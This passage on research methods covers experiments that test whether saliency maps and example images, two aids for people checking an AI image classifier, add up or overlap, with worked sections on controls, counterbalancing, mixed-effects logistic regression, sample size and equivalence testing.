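A second aid gives people more to look at, usually makes the task take longer and changes the screen layout. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues and Folke and colleagues, the second aid also added maps to the example photographs. Any of these changes could create an interaction even if the information in the two aids combined additively.

The extra maps are the easiest problem to fix. The map should appear only on the picture people are judging, whether or not they also see examples. To test whether maps on the examples help, a researcher can add a group that sees maps on both the picture and the examples, and compare it with the group that sees a map on the picture and plain examples.

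The experiment can control for the amount of material with filler aids, which take up the same space as a real aid but contain nothing useful. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that researchers commonly compare an explanation with no explanation, though some use random or uninformative ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also describes such "placebic" explanations as relatively underused. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solving chess puzzles were about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with useful ones, but scored higher with the useful ones. Lukassen and colleagues used explanations written for a different case as their placebo and concluded that the presence of text, rather than its content, made their language models more confident.

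In the model experiment, the screen has one panel for the map and one for the examples. If an aid is absent, its panel can be empty or contain a filler. Using both versions requires seven groups, because the group with two real aids belongs to both sets. Suppose people reject the following shares of wrong labels:

| Unused panels | Neither aid | Map | Examples | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
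| Empty | 50% | 60% | 58% | 62% | −6 points |
| Filled | 47% | 57% | 55% | 62% | −3 points |

In this invented case, a second panel lowers performance by 3 points whatever it contains, which accounts for half of the apparent overlap. The other half comes from the content of the aids. A developer deciding what to put on the screen needs the first row, because real users will also have to deal with the clutter. A psychologist studying whether the map and the examples give people the same information needs the second row.

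Fillers are hard to design, though. A map borrowed from another picture might highlight a patch of sky above the barn and persuade people that the AI had made a mistake. The 2024 survey also cites a study in which meaningless numbers presented as an explanation led both AI experts and non-experts to trust the AI too much. A plain second copy of the picture and four labelled photographs of unrelated objects would be safer. But if people realise that a panel is useless, they will skip it, and it will take up less of their attention than a real aid would. Comparing the group that sees two fillers with the group that sees two empty panels at least shows whether the fillers change people's decisions.

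The experiment also needs a separate control for viewing time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people took about 15 minutes to judge 150 pictures. That is an average of six seconds each, which is very little time to look at the ten images shown to people with both aids. When Alqaraawi and colleagues showed too many examples in pilot studies, participants tended to look at only a random few.

Recording viewing time is useful, but the aids affect it, so adjusting for it afterwards causes the same problem as adjusting for buzzing time in Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz. Researchers should instead assign the time at random, for example by showing every group some pictures for 10 seconds and others for 30. If the aids overlap much less at 30 seconds, people probably lacked the time to use both at 10 seconds.

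Smaller differences between conditions can matter too. The panels should stay in the same place for each participant, with the map on the left for half the participants and on the right for the rest. Every group should also answer the same questions. Kayser and colleagues asked doctors how useful each explanation had been, partly to encourage them to engage with it. A group that sees no explanations can't be asked this, so asking it could make the conditions differ in more than the aid.

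### Good aids and misleading ones

An experiment that uses only good aids can't show what happens when one misleads people. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate 160 cases, then chose 80 so that the quality of the explanations varied as evenly as possible. An experiment with two aids should vary the quality of each independently, so that people sometimes see a good map with misleading examples and sometimes the reverse.

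For the barn picture that the AI labeled "flagpole", researchers could create a misleading map by computing it for the label "barn" and presenting it as the reason for "flagpole". The map would highlight the building and hide the AI's reliance on the weathervane. Misleading examples could be flagpole photographs with a prominent barn. Each picture should appear with good aids for some participants and misleading aids for others. Otherwise, the effect of an unusual picture could be mistaken for an effect of aid quality. Researchers should tell participants about the deception at the end.

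### One condition each, or all four?

Giving each person all four conditions makes the estimate more precise. Suppose one person rejects 60% of wrong labels without aids, 70% with the map, 65% with examples and 72% with both, while another scores 20 points lower in every condition. The interaction is −3 points for both people, because the difference in their general ability cancels out. If each person saw only one condition, a group that happened to have higher general ability would make its aid look better than it is.

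The disadvantage is carry-over, where what people learn in one condition affects them in the next. Someone who has seen maps of the AI's mistakes may remain suspicious after the maps disappear. If that suspicion raises only the no-aid score by 5 points, the interaction also rises by 5. But if it raises the no-aid score and both single-aid scores by 5 points each, the interaction falls by 5. Carry-over can therefore make an overlap look either smaller or larger.

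Counterbalancing spreads these effects across the conditions by giving different people different orders. There are 24 possible orders, but four are enough for each condition to appear once in every position and once immediately after every other condition:

| Participants | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | No aid | Map | Both | Examples |
| Quarter 2 | Map | Examples | No aid | Both |
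| Quarter 3 | Examples | Both | Map | No aid |
| Quarter 4 | Both | No aid | Examples | Map |

The pictures should also rotate, so that each one appears in all four conditions but nobody sees it twice. Counterbalancing deals well with tiredness and practice, which affect every condition, but it can't remove a lasting effect of one aid. Analysing the first column alone provides a check, because nobody has seen another condition by then. If the interaction there differs from the one in the full data, carry-over may be the cause, although the first-column estimate is much less precise.

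Kayser and colleagues told people that each condition used a different AI and added three-minute breaks between conditions. The story about different AIs may discourage people from applying what they have learned, but ordinary overseers work with the same AI for months and do learn about it.

Jain and colleagues gave each of their ten conditions a separate pool of participants. They also remeasured unaided accuracy, because it may vary with practice and with the time of day or week. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in their first round to 82.7% in their third. Combining the no-aid group from the first round with the other three groups from the third would have lowered the estimated interaction by 7.6 points if accuracy in each of those three had risen equally. All four groups should therefore run at the same time.

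Maps and examples can change what people believe about the AI, so assigning each person to only one condition is safer. This loses precision, but researchers can recover much of it by having everyone first judge 20 pictures with the AI's label but no aid, then continue in their assigned condition. Accuracy on the first 20 pictures measures each person's ability before they see any aid. When participants are scarce, as doctors are, giving everyone all four conditions may be the only practical option.

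### Who takes part, and for what reward

To find out whether expertise changes the interaction, an experiment must test both experts and novices in all four conditions. Crowdworkers recognise barns in pictures as well as anyone, so they are suitable for that task, but they can't stand in for radiologists. A specialist may learn nothing new from an aid that shows a novice what pneumonia looks like. Kayser and colleagues recruited doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but weren't specialists, because they expected this group to engage with the AI without relying on it completely.

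Casolin and colleagues combined 95 crowdworkers, 133 psychology students and 46 people recruited in person at a university. The crowdworkers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer, while the others received course credit or a coffee voucher. With a mixed sample like this, researchers should assign conditions separately within each source, so that most of the people paid for accuracy don't end up in one condition.

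Pay can also affect the interaction directly. Yang and colleagues paid a flat $2.50, so people earned more per hour by answering faster. People with both aids had the most to look at, so they had the most reason to skip material. A bonus for good decisions would reduce this temptation, especially if it reflected the relative seriousness of the two kinds of mistake.

Researchers seldom examine such effects. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually without explaining how the amount was chosen, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. The few that varied the rewards had mixed results. One found an effect on over-reliance, and another found no effect of the stakes on trust. Only five studies discussed how they explained the payment to participants.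 A short quiz on the payment rule would help, because even a well-designed bonus does little if participants misunderstand it.

### Three or more aids

Each new aid doubles the number of combinations to test, so three aids need 8 conditions and six need 64. *Two-level non-regular fractional factorial designs for public health studies* names cost as a main disadvantage of testing every combination. A fractional factorial design saves money by testing a chosen subset, but it can't separate certain effects from each other.

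With three aids, testing only half of the combinations is not enough to detect an interaction. Suppose people reject 30% of wrong labels without aids and 40% with the map, the examples or both. A third aid, the AI's confidence score, has no effect. One standard half-design has four groups, who see the map alone (40%), the examples alone (40%), the score alone (30%) or all three (40%). The two groups with the score average 35% and the two without it average 40%, so the score appears to lower the rejection rate by 5 points. That difference comes entirely from the overlap between the effects of the map and the examples. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments* recommends fractional designs like this one only where researchers expect interactions to be negligible, so this design is unsuitable for testing additivity.

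Half-designs become more useful as the number of aids grows. With four aids, the usual version still cannot separate the interaction between the map and the examples from the interaction between the other two aids. With five, researchers can estimate each pair's interaction if they assume that no three aids interact. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes such a trial, which tested five components using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The trial's designers accepted the assumption because their theory predicted no sizeable interactions among three or more components.

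With six aids, the required assumption is even weaker. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features of audit* tested six changes to feedback reports using 32 of the 64 possible combinations. In this design, the interaction between any two changes is confounded only with the four-way interaction among the other four.

Interactions among three aids on an overseer's screen are quite plausible, because a person might read any two panels but give up when there are three. A developer with three aids should therefore test all eight combinations, or drop the least promising aid and test all four combinations of the other two.

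## How should the results be analysed, and how many participants are needed?

In the four-group experiment, each person accepts or rejects the AI's labels on a mix of error trials and correct trials. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the usual method is logistic regression, which adds effects in log-odds. The regression needs one term for the map, one for the examples and one for having both. It also needs a separate set of these terms for correct trials, because an aid that helps people reject wrong labels may lead them to reject correct ones too.

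### The regression model

For person i and picture j, the log-odds of a right answer are

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 M_i + \beta_2 E_i + \beta_3 M_i E_i + C_j\,(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 M_i + \gamma_2 E_i + \gamma_3 M_i E_i) + \text{person}_{ij} + \text{picture}_{ij}$$

M is 1 for people who have the map and 0 for everyone else, E is coded the same way for examples, and C is 1 when the AI's label is correct. The product ME is 1 only for people with both aids. The last column of the table gives the estimates that Folke and colleagues published for their prediction task, with adversarial errors as the error trials.

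| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds of a right answer on error trials, without aids | −1.06 |
| β₁ | Effect of the map alone on error trials | +1.01 |
| β₂ | Effect of examples alone on error trials | +0.46 |
| β₃ | Interaction on error trials | −0.53 |
| γ₀ | Difference between correct and error trials, without aids | +4.64 |
| γ₁ | How much the map's effect differs on correct trials | −1.71 |
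| γ₂ | How much the examples' effect differs on correct trials | −2.01 |
| γ₃ | How much the interaction differs on correct trials | +1.18 |

The interaction on correct trials is β₃ + γ₃, or +0.65. The coefficient β₃ alone is the interaction only for trials coded as zero, not for the whole experiment. If Folke and colleagues had coded correct trials as zero, β₃ would have been +0.65 with the same data.

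The last two parts of the equation allow for differences between people and between pictures:

$$\text{person}_{ij} = u_i + v_i C_j \qquad\qquad \text{picture}_{ij} = w_j + a_j M_i + b_j E_i + d_j M_i E_i$$

Here u is how much better or worse than average a person does on error trials, and v is how much that changes on correct trials. Some pictures are easier than others, which w captures, while a, b and d let the benefit of the map, the examples and the combination vary between pictures. These terms are called random effects because the model treats the people and pictures as samples from larger populations. The terms u and w are random intercepts, because they only shift the baseline. The others are random slopes, because they let an effect vary between people or pictures. If each person went through all four conditions, the model would also need random slopes for how much the aids help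 each person.

### From log-odds to percentage points

According to the coefficients above, a map multiplies the odds of predicting an adversarial error by 2.7 for people without examples and by 1.6 for people with them. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.59, which is e^β₃. Norton, Wang and Ai point out in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that a figure like this is a ratio of odds ratios, which researchers often misread as an odds ratio. A developer can't tell from it how many more errors people will catch.

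To get the interaction in percentage points, the researcher first converts the log-odds for each condition into a probability, using F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and then compares the four probabilities:

$$\text{interaction} = F(\beta_0+\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3) - F(\beta_0+\beta_1) - F(\beta_0+\beta_2) + F(\beta_0)$$

For the adversarial errors, this is 47.0 − 48.8 − 35.4 + 25.7 = −11.5 points.

The interaction in percentage points can even have the opposite sign from β₃, as Ai and Norton (2003) showed in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*. Suppose people catch 73.1% of errors unaided and 88.1% with either aid alone, an increase of 1 in log-odds. If β₃ is +0.25, people with both aids catch 96.3%. The aids are super-additive in log-odds, but the interaction in percentage points is 96.3 − 88.1 − 88.1 + 73.1 = −6.8. Ai and Norton found 72 economics articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction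 terms in models like this one, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) explains the reversal by describing someone deciding whether to buy a house. How much they like the house and how good an investment it is may be unrelated, but once they are almost certain to buy, neither can raise the probability much further. Simonsohn calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" and uses "conceptual" for cases where the two variables influence each other. In the earlier numerical example, the interaction would have been −7.8 points if β₃ were zero, so that part is mechanical and the remaining +1.0 is conceptual. For the adversarial errors, the mechanical part is +1.7 points and the conceptual part is −13.1, so the curve does not explain why the aids look sub-additive.

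The p-value for β₃ doesn't apply to the interaction in percentage points either, so the researcher needs a separate confidence interval. One way to get it is by simulation:

1. Draw 10,000 sets of coefficients from the range that the fitted model considers plausible, using the standard errors and the correlations between the coefficients.
2. For each set, calculate the four probabilities and the interaction.
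3. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the 10,000 interactions.

Norton and colleagues use a formula called the delta method, which usually gives a similar answer. Both approaches need the correlations between coefficients, which Folke and colleagues did not publish. If the estimates for the four groups are equally precise, the standard error is about 3.9 points and the interval runs from about −19 to −4.

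These probabilities are for a typical person judging a typical picture, and they can differ from the average probability across people and pictures. For example, if two people have log-odds of 0 and 4, they are right 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%, but the typical log-odds of 2 correspond to 88%. A developer wants to know the average, so the researcher should calculate the probability for every combination of person and picture under each condition, and average these before comparing the conditions. Simonsohn describes an objection by the econometrician William Greene, who thinks it is fairly meaningless to average an interaction that is positive in some cases and negative in others. Reporting easy and hard pictures separately would help to show such variation.

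### What the image experiment's regression left out

Folke and colleagues' regression is close to the model above, but they tested seven terms at once, which does not isolate the interaction. A test of additivity would remove only the three terms that involve the map and the examples together. Much of the improvement in fit probably came from two of the other terms, whose coefficients of −1.71 and −2.01 are about eight and ten standard errors from zero.

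The evidence against additivity on adversarial errors is β₃ (p ≈ .002), but its standard error of 0.17 is probably too small because the regression had random intercepts and no random slopes.

The missing slope for people is v, which lets someone do well on correct trials and badly on errors. Belief projection produces this pattern. Two people who project to very different degrees may have similar overall accuracy, so a model with only one intercept per person would treat them as nearly alike. It would then count one person's 30 answers to adversarial errors almost as if they came from 30 different people.

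A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The published standard errors imply that people's scores on adversarial errors had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 30 pictures, chance alone would produce about 9 points, so real differences between people would have to be small. Folke and colleagues don't report the actual standard deviation. If it was 20 points, the standard error of the interaction would be 6.3 points instead of 3.9, and the confidence interval would run from −24 to +1. The estimate would still suggest sub-additivity, but it would no longer be statistically significant.

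Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated a similar omission. Each simulated experiment had 24 people and tested for an interaction between a factor that differed between people and one that varied within each person. No such interaction existed, but with only a random intercept in the model, it was significant in 17% of experiments when each person gave 4 answers per condition, and in 40% when each gave 16. Adding the missing slope reduced the rate to about 6%. The simulated answers were on a continuous scale, so the rates may differ for right-or-wrong answers.

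The regression also lacked slopes for pictures. It had an intercept for each label the AI had chosen, so some labels could be harder to predict than others, but it treated a map as equally helpful for all of them. That is doubtful, since maps lowered accuracy on some pictures in Yang, Folke and Shafto's study. If the interaction varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the standard error of β₃ rises from 0.17 to 0.25. With a standard deviation of about 1.15, β₃ is no longer significant. This extra uncertainty matters only when generalising beyond those 30 adversarial pictures to new ones an overseer will see.

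*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of experiments in which every person and every test item appeared in every condition. Models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 44% to 50% of experiments, compared with about 6% for models with all the random slopes the design allowed. Barr and colleagues recommend always including these slopes. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object that this can make real effects harder to detect when the data don't support such a complex model. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, this loss of power was small even when effects did not vary between people or items.

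A model with every slope may also fail to produce stable estimates, and the researcher then has to simplify it. Barr found that the most important slope is the one for the most complex combination of conditions that the same person or item is tested under. In a simulation with three factors, leaving out only that slope gave false positives in 10% to 24% of experiments, which was worse than having no slopes at all. Keeping it and dropping the others gave 5% to 6%. In a test of two aids, this slope is d, the slope for having both, for the pictures and v for the people.

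### How many people?

The sample size follows from the standard error of the interaction. Suppose each person has one score, the share of wrong labels they reject, and these scores have a standard deviation of σ within each group. With n people per group, each group's average has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction adds and subtracts four such averages, so their variances add up:

$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

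The average effect of the map is the difference between the average for the two groups that have it and the average for the two that don't. Each of these averages has a variance of σ²/(2n), so their difference has a standard error of σ/√n, half that of the interaction.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting the interaction Δ equal to 2.8 × 2σ/√n and solving for n gives

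$$n = \left(\frac{5.6\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With σ = 0.20, the formula gives the following:

| Effect to detect | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged effect of 10 points | 31 | 125 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 125 | 500 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 500 | 2,000 |

An interaction as large as the averaged effect therefore needs 4 times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, treats the factor of 16 as a default for cases where a treatment works for everyone but somewhat better for some people. The factor may be smaller when two aids overlap. If each aid adds 10 points alone and the second adds nothing to the first, the averaged effect of each is only 5 points and the interaction is −10, so the interaction needs no more people than the averaged effect.

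It still needs many more people than a simple test of one aid. About 125 people in two groups are enough to detect that the map alone adds 10 points. Detecting that examples are completely redundant when people also have the map takes 500 people in four groups. If the examples are only half redundant, adding 5 points instead of 10, detecting this takes 2,000 people.

An interaction must be twice as large as an averaged effect to be detected with the same power. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) traces some researchers' belief that interactions are as easy to detect as main effects to a correct statement on a reputable website that, under effect coding, power is the same for all regression coefficients of the same size. Effect coding uses −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which makes the coefficient half of an averaged effect but a quarter of an interaction.

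By this formula, with σ = 0.20, an experiment with 40 people per group, like that of Folke and colleagues, has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 18 points. With 16 people per group, as in Si and colleagues' experiment, the interaction would have to be 28 points. Small experiments also overestimate the interactions they detect. With 31 people per group, the standard error is about 7 points, so a true interaction of 5 points will produce a significant result only about 10% of the time. Gelman shows that significant estimates in this situation average 2.4 standard errors, which here is about 17 points, more than three times the true interaction.

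Researchers can reduce σ in two ways. The first is to give each person more error trials. With 24, luck contributes about 10 points to the spread of scores and real differences between people perhaps 17, which combine to give a σ of about 20. With only 8, luck contributes 17 points, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 185 people per group instead of 125. The second is to measure people's accuracy before they get any aid. If that score correlates at 0.6 with their later accuracy, adjusting for it reduces the number needed per group from 125 to about 80.

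Researchers can use a small pilot to check whether people understand the task, but not to estimate how large an interaction to expect. With 10 people per group, the standard error of that estimate is nearly 13 points.

### How many pictures?

Recruiting more people does not make up for having too few pictures. If the interaction differs from picture to picture with a standard deviation of τ, and there are q error pictures, the standard error becomes

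$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{q}}$$

Adding participants shrinks only the first part. The next table shows the approximate chance of detecting a 10-point interaction when σ and τ are both 0.20. Each person judges 24 error pictures, either the same 24 as everyone else or 24 drawn at random from a pool of 96.

| People per group | 24 error pictures | Pool of 96 error pictures |
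|---|---|---|
| 125 | 45% | 68% |
| 250 | 55% | 87% |
| 500 | 61% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 69% | Over 99% |

The 125 people per group from the earlier calculation are therefore enough only if the interaction is about the same on every picture. If τ is 0.20, a study with 24 pictures can't reach an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, however many people take part. The 0.20 is a guess, because nobody has published an estimate of τ for maps and examples.

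In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe the same limit for experiments that compare two conditions. They cite a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 test cases. If an experiment has 300 participants and 10 cases, or the reverse, they advise adding to the 10. Adding cases need not mean more work for each participant. If 30 people all judge the same 15 cases, the experiment covers 15, but if three groups of 10 each judge a different set of 15, it covers 45. Every case should still appear in all four conditions.

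The total number of answers is therefore a poor guide to sample size. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments in which each person sees every condition, for example 40 people each responding to 40 items. An oversight experiment with 40 people per group and 40 error pictures would meet that target. But if people's real abilities differ by 17 points, the standard error of the interaction would be about 6 points before counting variation between pictures.

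### When the interaction is close to zero

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that two aids are additive. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, for example, the estimated interaction for self-reliance (−1.5 points) was too imprecise to show whether the losses were additive.

An equivalence test checks whether the interaction is small enough to ignore. The researcher first chooses the smallest interaction that would matter. Suppose the examples add 10 points on their own, and a developer would include them beside a map only if they still added at least 5. An overlap of more than 5 points would change the decision, so the limits are −5 and +5. The researcher tests whether the interaction is above −5 and whether it is below +5, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. For the bird experiment, that interval runs from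 about −13 to +10, so the result doesn't show equivalence even with limits of ±10.

Showing equivalence also takes large samples. If the true interaction is exactly zero and σ is 0.20, a study needs about 550 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±5 points, or about 140 per group for ±10 points. Variation between pictures raises both numbers.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the observed result. One hypothesis might be that the interaction is zero, and the other that it comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of k. For an estimate x with standard error s, the Bayes factor in favour of additivity is

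$$BF = \sqrt{\frac{s^2+k^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\left[-\frac{x^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2}-\frac{1}{s^2+k^2}\right)\right]$$

A value of 10 means the result is ten times as likely under additivity as under the alternative. With k = 10 points, the bird experiment gives 1.7, which is almost no evidence either way. With k = 20 it gives 3.0, because the alternative now assigns more probability to large interactions, which did not occur. Researchers should therefore choose k before they see the data.

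For the adversarial errors, the strength of the evidence for an interaction depends heavily on the standard error. With k = 10, the data favour an interaction by roughly 15 to 1 if the standard error is 3.9 points, but by less than 2 to 1 if it is 6.3 points.

*A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* used a Bayesian analysis in this way. Its three experiments found no reliable evidence that the structure of a mathematical expression influences the structure of the next sentence people produce, and the combined data suggested that the effect was more likely to be absent than present. The researchers recommend that future studies use more test items, because adding participants would eventually stop helping.

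If the evidence remains unclear, the researcher can only collect more data. In *Exploring “phasic” vs. “tonic” accounts of the effect of switch probability*, an interaction in a hearing experiment was marginally significant by the usual test, but the Bayesian evidence was only "anecdotal". The researchers used 64 participants instead of 48 in their next experiment. This shrinks a standard error by only about 13%, which will rarely settle an unclear interaction.

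### What to decide in advance

An analyst who can choose between log-odds and percentage points, and between adversarial errors, ordinary errors and correct trials, has six chances to find an interaction. Preregistration removes this freedom by putting the plan on public record before data collection starts. For an experiment with two aids, the plan should state:

- the scale on which the researchers will judge additivity, and why it suits their question
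- the smallest interaction that matters on that scale, and the numbers of people and pictures needed to detect it or rule it out
- that they will report error trials and correct trials separately, and which of the two is the main test
- the full regression, including its random slopes, and the order in which they will drop terms if it fails to produce stable estimates
- the limits for the equivalence test, or the value of k for the Bayes factor, and when they will stop recruiting
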